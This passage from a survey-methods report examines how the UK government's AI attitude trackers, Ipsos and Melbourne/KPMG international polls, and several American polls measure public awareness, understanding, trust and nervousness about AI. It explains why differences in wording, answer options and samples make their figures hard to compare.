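Savanta then asked people who had heard of AI to type "one word that best represents how you feel" about it. In 2021 many answers were about robots, computers and the future, but people also typed words such as "worry" and "scary". "Scary" was the most common answer in each of the next three waves, rising from 9% of people in 2022 (292 of 3,132) to 14% in 2024 (444 of 3,225). Over the same period, "worried" rose from 5% to 9% and "robot" fell from 7% to 3%.

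CDEI published these answers as word clouds, in which the most common words are the largest. "Scary" dominates the 2024 cloud, though 14% of people typed it. Many others chose a similar word, but the four most common answers ("scary", "worried", "unsure" and "concerned") together made up only about a third of the total. Mentions of "good" rose from 53 in 2023 to 116 in 2024.

Some people who found AI scary still expected it to be good for society. CDEI reported in 2023 that "scary" was the most common answer even among people who thought AI would be good for society, with 53 mentions to 42 for "interest". In 2024, 43% of people expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 33% expected a negative one.

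That lead for the optimists depends on how CDEI grouped the answers. People rated AI's future impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). In 2022 and 2023, CDEI counted scores of 4 to 7 as neutral, which covered 58% of people in both years. With that grouping, pessimists outnumbered optimists by 21% to 16% in 2022 and 25% to 14% in 2023. In 2024 only 20% were neutral, so CDEI must have narrowed the group, probably to a score of 5. The jump in optimism from 14% to 43% therefore comes mostly from the new grouping. The results suggest that many people were mildly hopeful, while those with strong views were more often negative.

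The tracker's questions about particular effects of AI are a better guide to the trend. The share expecting AI to harm job opportunities for people like themselves and their families rose from 34% in 2022 to 43% in 2023, then fell to 40% in 2024. The share expecting AI to improve healthcare fell from 57% to 51% and then stayed about the same. Pew found a similar pattern in the United States, where concern jumped between December 2022 and August 2023 and has changed little since.

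When Savanta asked people in 2022 about the most important issues facing the country, only 2% chose the use of data and AI, compared with 57% who chose the economy.

### People who are rarely online

An online survey misses people who don't use the internet, so Savanta also interviewed about 200 people by phone in each wave. From 2022, people qualified for the phone interviews if at least three of five statements applied to them, such as that they didn't tend to use email or felt more comfortable shopping in person than online. The group could therefore include people who sometimes go online. In 2022, 181 of the 200 were aged 55 or over.

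Awareness in this group rose from about 65% in 2022 to 85% in 2024. The share who said they could explain AI at least partially rose from 28% to 33% and then to about 37%. A sample of 200 has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the rise in awareness is much larger than chance would explain, but the rise in claimed understanding is only just larger. The 2021 interviews aren't comparable, because CDEI selected people differently that year and didn't weight the answers.

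Other results from the phone interviews are harder to believe. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society apparently rose from 3% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, while it rose by only five points in the online sample. Chance can't produce a jump that large. Perhaps people who rarely go online first heard about AI from that year's alarming news, but a change in how the interviewers asked the question or how CDEI grouped the answers could also explain it.

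In 2024 the phone group were as hopeful about society as online respondents, with 43% expecting a positive effect and 34% a negative one. They were much more pessimistic about themselves, with 17% expecting to benefit and 51% expecting to lose out. This reverses the usual pattern, in which people worry more about the country than about their own lives. That makes sense, since someone who struggles with online banking may well expect new technology to help other people instead. Only 77 people answered these questions, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points, but the gap is too wide for that to explain.

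CDEI reports the phone interviews separately, so its figure of 96% for awareness in 2024 covers only people who answer surveys online. Including people who are offline would hardly change it. According to DSIT, about 5% of UK adults hadn't used the internet in the previous three months. If 85% of them had heard of AI, the national figure would drop by about half a point. Leaving them out matters much more for results about the oldest people, since more than half of those aged 85 and over hadn't been online.

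### What "a partial explanation" means

Respondents to the tracker rated their own ability to explain AI and did not have to give an explanation. In its first report, CDEI allowed for some people claiming to know more than they do, and concluded that knowledge was limited "even with an expected degree of overclaim". Some people also understate what they know. In 2021, 70% of men and 56% of women said they could explain AI at least partially, but CDEI warned that women generally rate their own knowledge lower in surveys. Pew had the same difficulty with its recognition test, where women were more likely than men to answer "not sure".

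Another question from 2024 shows how little a partial explanation may contain. Savanta asked how much people knew about the use of data to train AI systems, which is central to how chatbots work. Thirty-four percent said they knew only a little and 37% said they knew nothing, a total of 71%. Since 71% also said they could explain AI at least partially, the two groups must overlap:

71 + 71 − 100 = 42

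So at least 42% of adults said they could explain AI while knowing little or nothing about how companies train it. They may have been right. "A computer program that answers questions like a person would" is a fair partial explanation that doesn't mention data, though it wouldn't help anyone understand why a chatbot makes things up.

People may also have changed what they count as a partial explanation. In 2021 someone might have felt they needed to know something about computing to choose that answer, while by 2024 having used ChatGPT could have been enough. The rise from 63% to 71% may therefore reflect more familiarity with AI products rather than better understanding of the technology, because the question doesn't distinguish between them.

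The answers still show how many people feel able to talk about AI and which groups feel left out of the conversation. If people overstate their knowledge by about the same amount each year, a large enough change in the answers also suggests a real change in what people know.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics body, also relied on self-ratings. In 2023 it asked adults whether they could explain AI and whether they could recognise when they were using it. The second question is harder to answer accurately, because people will probably discover that they can't explain AI when they try, but they usually never learn that they failed to notice it in a product. They could therefore sincerely say that they always recognise AI when they don't.

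### The same question in a random sample

In a government-supported survey, Ipsos put the tracker's knowledge question to a better sample. Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) reported in *AI Skills for Life and Work* that 97% of UK adults had heard of AI. Sixty-three percent could give a partial explanation, 17% could explain it in detail, and the other 17% couldn't explain it. Ipsos carried out the survey between 29 February and 7 March 2024, before the tracker's fourth wave, but the government didn't publish the results until 28 January 2026.

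Ipsos questioned 1,189 adults from its randomly recruited panel. The two groups who could explain AI add up to 80%, compared with 66% in the tracker six months earlier and 71% about five months later. The margin of error for a simple random sample of that size would be 2.3 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

The online panel claimed less knowledge of AI than the random sample, which is surprising because people who sign up for such panels spend a lot of time on the internet. Perhaps the people who accept Ipsos's invitation are better educated or more confident in ways that its weighting doesn't correct. The tracker's earlier questions about data, hacking and privacy could also have made its respondents more modest about what they know. The published results don't show which figure is closer to the truth.

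Fenton and colleagues concluded that "AI literacy levels are low" because only 17% of people said they could explain AI in detail. The conclusion may be right, but people were rating themselves, and if they set a high standard for "in detail", the figure would be low even in a well-informed country.

Ipsos found that among people who had heard of AI, only 28% felt confident in their ability to use AI tools, 21% felt unconfident, and 49% were neither. Many people who said they could explain AI must therefore have lacked confidence in using it. Keeping their information private when using AI was the skill respondents most often called important (62%) and the one in which they were least confident (15% felt confident).

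Although confidence was low, 73% had used AI in the past month, mostly as predictive text (72%), while 35% had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Only 53% reported using online recommendation algorithms, which are hard to avoid when shopping online or using social media. Some people apparently don't notice that they are using these algorithms, even when a survey names them.

### DSIT's survey of 30,698 people

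The largest and most recent of these surveys was run by DSIT between November 2025 and March 2026. It collected answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over at randomly chosen addresses. DSIT sent paper questionnaires to some households, including those where it expected everyone to be at least 65, so that people who aren't online could take part without a separate phone survey. About 3,600 people replied on paper.

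DSIT asked people to rate their own knowledge of AI, not to explain it. The question was "Before today, how much, if anything, did you know about Artificial Intelligence", with five possible answers from "never heard of this" to "a lot". Ninety-seven percent had at least heard of AI. Among 16- to 19-year-olds, 84% said they knew "a lot" or "a fair amount", compared with 48% of people aged 55 to 64, 19% of those aged 75 to 84, and 9% of those aged 85 and over. The tracker had grouped everyone over 55 together, which hid most of this decline.

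Use of generative AI also fell with age. At least 75% of adults under 45 had used it in the previous three months, compared with 8% of those aged 85 and over. When DSIT asked non-users for their reasons, 32% said they didn't know enough about AI. More, 44%, said they preferred to do things without it, so better information might not persuade them.

In the survey, 74% of people were concerned that information from AI might be inaccurate, 69% about privacy and security, 64% about false or misleading information and 63% about job losses. Only 3% had no concerns. People ticked their concerns on a list of 13, with no limit on how many they could choose and no way to show how much each one bothered them. Someone who relies on a chatbot every day and checks its facts would tick "information might be inaccurate" as readily as someone who refuses to use one.

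People agreed with the worries more readily than the benefits. The length of the list of worries doesn't fully explain this, because DSIT also gave people a list of 13 possible benefits. Easier access to information or advice was the most popular, at 47%, and 11% of people saw no benefits.

Yet their overall judgement was moderate. When DSIT asked them to rate the impact AI "is having on society as a whole" from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), 58% chose a score from 4 to 7. The most common score was 5, chosen by 20%. Only 8% gave the lowest score and 2% the highest. As with Pew's middle option, some people who chose middle scores may not have had a view.

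In the same survey, 57% of adults were very concerned about harmful AI-generated content online and 31% were somewhat concerned, a total of 88%. Given the overall scores, at least 46% of adults must have been concerned about such content and also given AI a middling score. A newspaper could use the survey to report that nearly nine in ten Britons are worried about harmful AI content, but not that most think AI is doing great damage.

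### Why the figures do not form one line

Putting these surveys on one chart would cause the problems shown in the table, even though the same department commissioned or supported them and they all cover UK adults.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Ages | People's rating of their own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, third wave | August 2023 | 4,225 from online panels | 18 and over | 66% could explain AI at least partially |
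| Ipsos | February–March 2024 | 1,189 from a random panel | 18 and over | 80% could explain AI at least partially |
| Tracker, fourth wave | July–August 2024 | 4,947 from online panels | 18 and over | 71% could explain AI at least partially |
| DSIT | November 2025–March 2026 | 30,698 from random addresses | 16 and over | 84% of those aged 16–19 and 9% of those aged 85 and over knew "a lot" or "a fair amount" |

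On such a chart, understanding of AI would rise by 14 points in about six months and then fall by 9 points by the summer. Dating the Ipsos survey by its publication would instead produce a steady rise from 66% to 71% to 80% between 2023 and 2026. That trend would be more believable, but it would be equally wrong.

DSIT's figures can't be used to extend the earlier series, because knowing "a fair amount" about AI is different from being able to give "a partial explanation" of it. Someone who knows "a little" could still explain it partially. The age range also changed. Including 16- and 17-year-olds, who belong to the age group that claims the most knowledge, raises the overall result slightly, while reaching more very old people lowers it.

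Awareness of AI appears steady, at 95%, 97%, 96% and 97%, but so few people haven't heard of AI that the figure has almost no room to rise. The samples also differ too much for changes of a point or two to be meaningful.

The figures on job losses are also not directly comparable. In the 2023 tracker, 45% chose job losses as one of the greatest risks of AI, while 63% ticked them as a concern in DSIT's survey two years later. But the tracker let people choose no more than three risks, so some people who were worried about job losses may have left them out.

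In 2022 and 2023 the tracker found that 58% of people gave a score from 4 to 7, and DSIT found the same share in 2025–26. The match could be a coincidence, so it doesn't show that opinion stayed the same. The tracker asked about AI's future impact, while DSIT asked about its impact now. The scales also differ. The tracker's runs from 0 to 10, with a midpoint of 5, so scores from 4 to 7 cover more of the positive side than the negative. DSIT's runs from 1 to 10, with a midpoint of 5.5, so the same range is balanced.

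DSIT plans to repeat its survey every year. Until it does, the survey gives a good picture of one winter and no trend.

### The direction of worry in autumn 2026

The evidence on the most recent trend comes from commercial pollsters. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that worry was growing. YouGov published it in September 2026, during a week of public warnings about the dangers of AI. If some of the interviews took place that week, part of the increase may be a reaction to the news and could fade.

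Other polls from that autumn had similar results, though they measured slightly different things. Ipsos (2026) found record anxiety among Britons about technology in general, including social media as well as AI. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the large AI companies. People can dislike a company without fearing its product, so this isn't direct evidence of worry about AI.

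People have kept using AI as their worry about it has grown. In October 2026, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half of Britons used it every week, despite their concerns about privacy and trust. DSIT's results from the previous winter imply a slightly lower figure, about 44% of adults. Fifty-nine percent of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months, and 75% of the users who answered online used it at least weekly. The two surveys are too different to prove that use grew in between, but both found that regular use was common, even though almost everyone in the country has some concern about AI.

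## International online surveys by Ipsos and the University of Melbourne

The UK government's surveys can't show whether the British are unusual. Online polls make that comparison cheaply, because a firm can put the same questions to people in dozens of countries within two weeks. Ipsos' *New Global Poll* (2019) describes an early example, an online survey of 20,107 adults in 27 countries for the World Economic Forum, which organises the annual Davos meeting. In spring 2019, 41% agreed that they were worried about the use of AI, 27% disagreed and 32% did neither. (The release gives two sets of dates, one starting in April and the other in May.)

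The worry was widespread but mild. Forty-eight percent wanted stricter rules for companies' use of AI and 40% for governments' use, but only 19% wanted to ban AI. Education made almost no difference to worry, and women were only slightly more worried than men (44% against 39%). Unlike the World Risk Poll, Ipsos gave every country the same weight, so the 41% figure for worry is an average of the countries' results.

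### Four statements repeated since 2021

In November and December 2021 Ipsos dropped the question about worry and began asking a new set of questions, which it has since repeated four times. Its *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives the wording. Respondents first read that AI means computers and robots "doing things that traditionally require using human intelligence". They then agreed or disagreed with a list of statements, including two about knowledge: "I have a good understanding of what artificial intelligence is" and "I know which types of products and services use artificial intelligence". Another statement said that such products "make me nervous". In 2023 Ipsos added a statement that they "make me excited".

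| Survey | Countries | Good understanding of AI | Know which products use it | Nervous | Excited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 28 | 64% | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Mid-2023 | 31 | 67% | 51% | 52% | 54% |
| April–May 2024 | 32 | 67% | 52% | 50% | 53% |
| March–April 2025 | 30 | 67% | 52% | 53% | 52% |

Nervousness rose by 13 points between the first two surveys, but the countries also changed. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia dropped out, and Ireland and New Zealand, where more than 60% were nervous, joined. In the 25 countries that took part both times, the average share who were nervous rose about 11 points, from 39.6% to 51.0%. Nervousness rose in all 25, by amounts ranging from 1 point in South Africa to 24 in Italy. ChatGPT came out about two-thirds of the way through the 18 months between the surveys. The timing fits Pew's American results, in which most of the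 rise in concern came after December 2022.

The later changes are so small that changes in the list of countries can produce them. Excitement was 53% in Ipsos (2024) and 52% in Ipsos (2025), but only the first survey included China, where 80% were excited. In the 30 countries surveyed in both years, average excitement was 52% each time, and nervousness rose by two points. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics about AI, gives the 2025 figure for nervousness as 52% rather than Ipsos's 53%. The 30 published country figures average 52.5%, so the difference is probably due to rounding.

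The latest edition, Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), covers 32 countries and reports little change since the jump between the first two surveys. Almost as many people were excited as nervous, and many were both. There was already some overlap in 2025, when 79% of respondents in Thailand were excited and 58% were nervous, so at least 37% must have been both.

The 41% who were worried in 2019 isn't directly comparable with the later figures, because 32% took neither side in that poll, compared with 9% on the statement about nervousness in 2024. Among people who did take a side, 60% were worried in 2019 and 55% were nervous in 2024. Worry therefore seems to have risen if neutral answers are included, but fallen if they are left out.

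### Understanding AI and knowing where it is

In every survey about 15 points fewer people have said they know which products use AI than have said they understand what AI is. Averages hide how much this gap varies, as these results from 2025 show:

| Country | Good understanding | Know which products use it | Gap in points | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 91% | 84% | 7 | 80% | 43% |
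| South Korea | 70% | 63% | 7 | 69% | 40% |
| India | 67% | 65% | 2 | 65% | 65% |
| Mexico | 75% | 63% | 12 | 65% | 54% |
| Brazil | 66% | 56% | 10 | 57% | 46% |
| Japan | 41% | 38% | 3 | 46% | 29% |
| Netherlands | 75% | 41% | 34 | 39% | 52% |
| Great Britain | 64% | 41% | 23 | 37% | 61% |
| United States | 66% | 44% | 22 | 38% | 64% |

At least 34% of Dutch respondents said they understood AI but did not say they knew where it is used. It is reasonable to give both answers, and older people were more likely to do so. In 2024, Ipsos found that 72% of Generation Z said they understood AI and 59% said they knew where it is used, a gap of 13 points. Among baby boomers, the figures were 58% and 36%, a gap of 22 points.

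The share of people who say they know which products use AI has hardly changed since 2021, although companies have since added AI to many more products. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* reported this in 2023, when nervousness had risen more than any other answer in the survey. People may have learned about chatbots while becoming less sure about other uses of AI.

These self-ratings don't show which countries know more about AI. It is hard to believe that Indonesians are more than twice as likely as the Japanese to understand AI. In 2025 Pew Research Center found much greater awareness of AI in Japan than in India, yet in the table far more Indians than Japanese claim a good understanding. The two surveys asked different questions and also reached different people, particularly in India.

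### The Melbourne and KPMG study

In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) asked more about what people do with AI and whether they had learned about it. Their team at the University of Melbourne surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The university shared the costs with KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm that advises companies on AI, but the researchers say they worked independently.

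| | All countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionally use AI regularly | 66% | 58% | 80% |
| Have had training in AI | 39% | 32% | 50% |
| Rate their own knowledge as more than limited | about half | 46% | 64% |
| Say they can use AI effectively | about 60% | 51% | 74% |
| Trust AI systems | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| Accept the use of AI | 72% | 65% | 84% |
| Employees who regularly use AI at work | 58% | 49% | 72% |

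The answers about training are probably more reliable than those about knowledge, because people can remember whether they took a course. The answers about using AI effectively are less reliable. Two in three employees told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half said they had made mistakes at work because of AI.

Some people also accept AI while being wary of trusting it. Since 72% accepted AI and 54% were wary of trusting it, at least 26% did both. The wary group includes people who were unsure as well as those who were unwilling. The University of Melbourne's press release, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, states that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI", which counts the unsure as unwilling.

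In countries where people used AI more at work, they also tended to trust it more. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) shows India and Nigeria highest on both measures, and the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Germany low on both. Trust may lead people to use AI, or good experiences with it may lead them to trust it.

### The divide is mostly about excitement

Ipsos's 2026 survey found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. The 2025 country results support only part of that description. This table shows the average of those results for each group, excluding Türkiye and South Africa, with differences calculated before rounding.

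| Group | Excited | Nervous | Excited minus nervous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven Asian countries | 69% | 50% | +19 |
| Six Latin American countries | 57% | 52% | +6 |
| Ten countries in continental Europe | 42% | 49% | −7 |
| Five English-speaking countries | 37% | 64% | −27 |

Continental Europeans were less excited than Asians or Latin Americans, but no more nervous. Nervousness was high mainly in the English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, Ireland, Great Britain and the United States), though also in India. Across all 30 countries, excitement and nervousness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.14, where −1 would mean that more excitement always went with less nervousness.

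Any explanation therefore has to account for both why people in Asia and Latin America say they are excited and why people in English-speaking countries say they are nervous, which may have different causes. Ipsos checked whether the age of a country's population explained these differences and found that it didn't.

### Economic growth

Ipsos' release for the first survey, *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development*, described a clear divide between emerging and high-income countries. People in emerging countries may have seen new technology arrive along with better jobs and rising incomes. People in rich countries with slow growth may see it more as a threat to what they already have.

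Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that the countries most excited about AI tend to be those where most people expect it to help the economy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable opinion of AI. The finding shows that countries hopeful about AI in one respect tend to be hopeful in another, but it doesn't explain why they are hopeful.

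National income doesn't explain the pattern well either. Singapore and South Korea are rich, and more than two-thirds of people in each were excited. But so were 61% of people in South Africa, where growth has been slow for years. Within countries, richer people were more positive, the reverse of the pattern between countries. In the 2021 survey, 57% of people with high household incomes said AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 50% of those with low incomes. The World Risk Poll had also found almost no difference between rich and poor countries in 2019.

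### Trust in government

In 2025 Ipsos asked people whether they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Eighty-one percent did in Singapore, 76% in Indonesia and 31% in the United States, the lowest share of any country surveyed. Ipsos suggested that this low trust could explain some of Americans' nervousness about AI.

Across the survey's 30 countries, trust in the government correlates strongly with excitement (0.71) but hardly at all with nervousness (0.04). The Japanese trusted their government about as little as Americans did (32%) and were the least nervous people in the survey. In Chile, 67% trusted the government and 60% were nervous. Low trust may help explain why Americans are nervous, but it doesn't explain nervousness in general.

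Even the link with excitement might arise partly because expecting good things from AI leads people to expect the government to cope with it.

### News coverage

The media plausibly make people in some countries more nervous about AI, but almost no one has tested this. A test would have to compare news coverage in many languages, and Ipsos did not discuss news coverage as an explanation.

Italy had the largest rise in nervousness between the first two surveys. Shortly before the second, in spring 2023, its data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline for about four weeks, which was big news and may have contributed to the rise. But nervousness also rose by 20 points in France, where nothing similar happened. The five most nervous Western countries share a language, which may matter because their people can read the same warnings from American researchers and executives. Any such effect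 would be hard to separate from everything else those countries have in common.

### The habit of agreeing

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, and this may be more common in some countries than in others. Respondents rate their agreement with every statement in the series, so this tendency would raise self-rated knowledge, excitement and nervousness together.

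Indians' answers fit this explanation, as between 65% and 67% agreed with each of the four statements. Ipsos also asked about something unrelated to AI, whether people trusted other people not to discriminate. Agreement was highest in Singapore (71%), Thailand (68%), Indonesia (67%) and India (66%), all countries with high excitement about AI. Either people there are more trusting of everyone, or they agree more readily with survey statements.

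Subtracting nervousness from excitement gives a rough correction, because a habit that raises both answers equally cancels out. India, where 65% are excited, has a difference of zero. Japan, which the firm described as neither excited nor nervous, has a difference of +17 and looks fairly positive. Regions still differ, as the last column of the earlier table shows, and the correlation with trust in government remains, at 0.55.

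In 2025, 79% of people in the seven Asian countries and 81% in the five English-speaking ones agreed with another statement, that products should have to disclose their use of AI. If people in the Asian countries simply agreed with everything, their share should have been higher here too. The habit of agreeing probably exaggerates the excitement in some countries, but it can't be the main cause of the divide.

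### Who is missing from the online samples

A more serious problem is that Ipsos reached different kinds of people in different countries. It considers its samples representative of adults under 75 in 17 of the 30 countries. In another 12, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Thailand, it warns that respondents were more urban, more educated or better off than the population, and that the results describe only the more "connected" part of the population. The Indian sample covers only urban residents in the higher social classes.

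This warning applies to 12 of the 13 countries where a majority was excited. The exception, South Korea, had a representative sample. In the other 16 countries with representative samples, no more than 49% of people were excited. Comparing Mexico with Germany in this survey therefore largely means comparing connected Mexicans with Germans in general.

The bias raises some answers more than others. Ipsos published the 2021 results by education:

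| Statement | Low education | High education |
|---|---|---|
| Good understanding of AI | 56% | 71% |
| Know which products use it | 44% | 58% |
| More benefits than drawbacks | 45% | 59% |
| AI products make me nervous | 41% | 40% |

A sample with too many educated people would therefore overstate knowledge and optimism but measure nervousness roughly accurately. This matches the pattern across regions, where excitement varies widely but nervousness is similar in most of them.

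A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that highly educated people make up 60% of a sample but only 20% of the population, and that they replace people with little education. The share who see more benefits than drawbacks would then be too high by:

0.4 × (59 − 45) ≈ 6 points

Weighting could remove some of that, but it can't supply the views of people who are never online. In the World Risk Poll, people without internet access were 16 points less likely to expect AI to help. If half of a country's adults were offline, leaving them out would raise the share expecting AI to help by about 8 points. The two effects overlap, so together they would add less than 14 points. Asia's lead over continental Europe in excitement is 27 points, which is more than these effects could explain. Latin America's lead is only 15 points, and biased samples could account for much of it,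 even though most Latin Americans are online.

Surveys with better samples support that distinction. East Asians were hopeful in the World Risk Poll and Latin Americans mostly weren't, and in Pew Research Center's 25-country survey, South Koreans were far less concerned than Brazilians. These surveys asked different questions, so they can't be used to correct the figures for excitement. They suggest that enthusiasm in parts of Asia is real and that enthusiasm in Latin America is mainly found among people with internet access.

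India offers a partial test of how online sampling affects the results, because Ipsos changed how it reached people there. In 2021 it surveyed Indians online, and 72% said they understood AI. By 2025 it was interviewing about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, and 67% said so, although the average across all countries had risen by three points. The share of Indian respondents who were nervous about AI rose from 53% to 65%. Opinion may also have changed in those years, and the newer sample still left out villages and poorer townspeople.

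For the Melbourne study, the problem could reverse the main comparison. Gillespie and colleagues found that 80% of people in emerging economies regularly used AI, against 58% in advanced ones. People who are offline can hardly use a chatbot, so if 80% of those online use AI, the national share is:

share of adults online × 80%

In a country where 60% of adults are online, that gives 48%, which is below the figure for advanced economies. The lead disappears once fewer than about 73% of adults are online. If people who are offline know little about AI, the lead in self-rated knowledge, 64% to 46%, also disappears once fewer than about 72% are online. The corrected figure probably still overstates AI use, because people who sign up for online surveys probably use AI more than other internet users do.

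## How wording, answer options and samples change the result

International surveys can disagree because pollsters reach different kinds of people in different countries. But results also vary widely among good samples of a single country. In November 2026 Roser, who founded the research site Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from that year, all with probability samples and published wording. They were Pew's June survey, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an October Ipsos poll for two news organisations, reported in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

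### Roser's five American surveys

The last column of the table divides the negative share by the positive one.

| Survey | What people judged | Negative | Middle answer | Positive | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | Whether more AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | 5.8 |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% | 4.3 |
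| Annenberg, June–July | Whether AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative or positive | 39% | 35% | 18% | 2.2 |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more harm or more good in their day-to-day lives | 55% | not offered | 34% | 1.6 |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, October | Whether AI is bad or good for society | 57% | not offered | 42% | 1.4 |

Roser's main finding is that more people answered negatively than positively in every survey. The size of the gap depends heavily on whether pollsters offered a middle option. Between 9% and 18% of people answered positively in surveys with a middle option, compared with 34% to 42% in surveys without one.

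Gallup's survey and the October poll are the most comparable, since both asked about society as a whole. If opinion didn't change between May and October and the other differences in wording had no effect, removing the middle answer added 18 points to the negative side (from 39% to 57%) and 33 points to the positive side (from 9% to 42%). On that rough estimate, about two-thirds of the people who say AI does equal harm and good would call it good if they had to choose. The same public could therefore produce a ratio of negative to positive answers of either 4.3 or 1.4, and the statement that only 9% of Americans are positive about AI leaves out most of those who are mildly in favour.

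Annenberg's and Gallup's surveys both had a middle option, but twice as many people were positive in Annenberg's. Annenberg offered "somewhat positive" as well as "very positive", so mild optimists had an answer that matched their view. It also asked about the next ten years, and people may hope for benefits they don't see yet.

In every survey that measured strength of feeling, more people held strongly negative views of AI than strongly positive ones. In the October poll, 17% said AI was extremely bad for society and 2% said it was extremely good. In Annenberg's survey, 21% expected a very negative impact and 8% a very positive one. Young adults were not clearly more favourable than everyone else in any of the surveys, but the surveys differ on whether young adults were the most negative. In the October poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those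 aged 40 and over, but in Pew's survey the oldest group was the most concerned.

Several other common claims depend on which survey is cited. Most Americans answered negatively in three of the five surveys, but only 39% did in the other two. Roser points out that concern isn't confined to one party, since 49% of Republicans in Pew's survey were mainly concerned and only about one in ten were mainly excited. In the October poll, however, 51% of Republicans said AI was good for society and 47% said it was bad.

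The recent trend is also uncertain. Gallup's share of negative answers fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and then rose to 39%, while Pew's stayed between 50% and 52%. Quinnipiac's rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of that rise came from people who had previously given no opinion, but even among those who gave an opinion, the negative share rose from 54% to 62%.

Roser's title, which says that more Americans are negative about AI "no matter how you ask", is too strong. In the October poll, people were evenly split on whether AI was good (50%) or bad (49%) for them personally. Fox News' *Inside the 'good, bad and unthinkable' of artificial intelligence* reports a similar pattern among voters, 50% of whom called AI good in day-to-day life and 37% good for society. Just Capital (2026) found that 66% of the public expected AI to be a net positive for society within five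 years, which is hard to reconcile with the 42% in the October poll. This is one result against five, but it shows that a question about society can also draw mostly positive answers.

The subject of a question can affect the answers more than its format does. Annenberg used the same answer scale to ask about AI's impact on 13 areas of life. People who expected a positive impact outnumbered those who expected a negative one by 41 points for medical research, while those who expected a negative impact led by 63 points for personal privacy.

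### The term and the definition

Published surveys differ in several ways at once, so to isolate the effect of wording, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people from the same sample to different versions of a question.

Zhang and Dafoe did this in their 2018 survey. The list of ten technologies that they showed to Americans came with one of four questions. About 500 people each said which of the ten used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics. Zhang and Dafoe give the results in their appendix, including these:

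| Technology | AI | Automation | Machine learning | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistants | 63% | 67% | 59% | 45% |
| Google Search | 36% | 52% | 45% | 22% |
| Netflix or Amazon recommendations | 28% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Driverless cars and trucks | 56% | 68% | 53% | 60% |
| Industrial robots | 40% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Social robots | 64% | 64% | 59% | 62% |

The term mattered for nine of the ten technologies, all except social robots. So people probably pictured different machines when Pew asked about "automation" in 2018 and about "AI" in 2024.

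Wording can change what people picture without changing their opinion. Zhang and Dafoe also asked people whether they agreed that a technology requires careful management, and randomly varied whether the statement named AI, robots or both. Agreement was 84% for AI and 82% for each of the other versions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test of wording, because hardly anyone objects to careful management. The term might matter more for a question that divides people.

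In experiments on software that makes decisions about people, the term used for the software affected how people judged it. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested ten terms, including "computer program", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". In their first study, with 397 participants, the term affected how people saw the system, such as how complex they thought it was. In the second, 622 people read short stories about decisions at work, such as hiring, and the term affected their evaluations of the system, such as how much they trusted it. The participants had little other information about the system, which is also true of most people who answer a one-line question about AI.

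Naming a familiar product may make answers more favourable. In July 2025, Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters about "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT", and 48% said they were good for America while 28% said bad. A month earlier, Pew had found five times as many people mainly concerned as mainly excited. By December, Napolitan's results were 41% good and 40% bad, so the wording doesn't guarantee a positive result.

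Definitions seem to matter less than terms. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2021), an eight-country study by Kelley, Yang and colleagues, began with a pilot survey of 1,300 Americans in 2018. Some of them received a definition of AI and others didn't, and the two groups gave similar answers. With 650 people in each group, though, the margin of error for a difference would be about 5 points, so the pilot could have missed a small effect. It is also weak evidence about definitions that come with examples. Zhang and Dafoe's examples included diagnosing skin cancer and blocking spam, which could easily make people feel more positive about AI. Pew's definition, which it dropped after 2021, mentioned only tasks such as recognising speech.

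The time frame of a question may matter too. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* that answers about automation can differ greatly depending on whether the question covers five years or a lifetime. But when Zhang and Dafoe asked whether automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminated, the answers were about the same whether the question mentioned 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no period. About a quarter of people in every version said they didn't know, and many others may not have had a timetable in mind.

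### Agreeing with a statement or choosing between two

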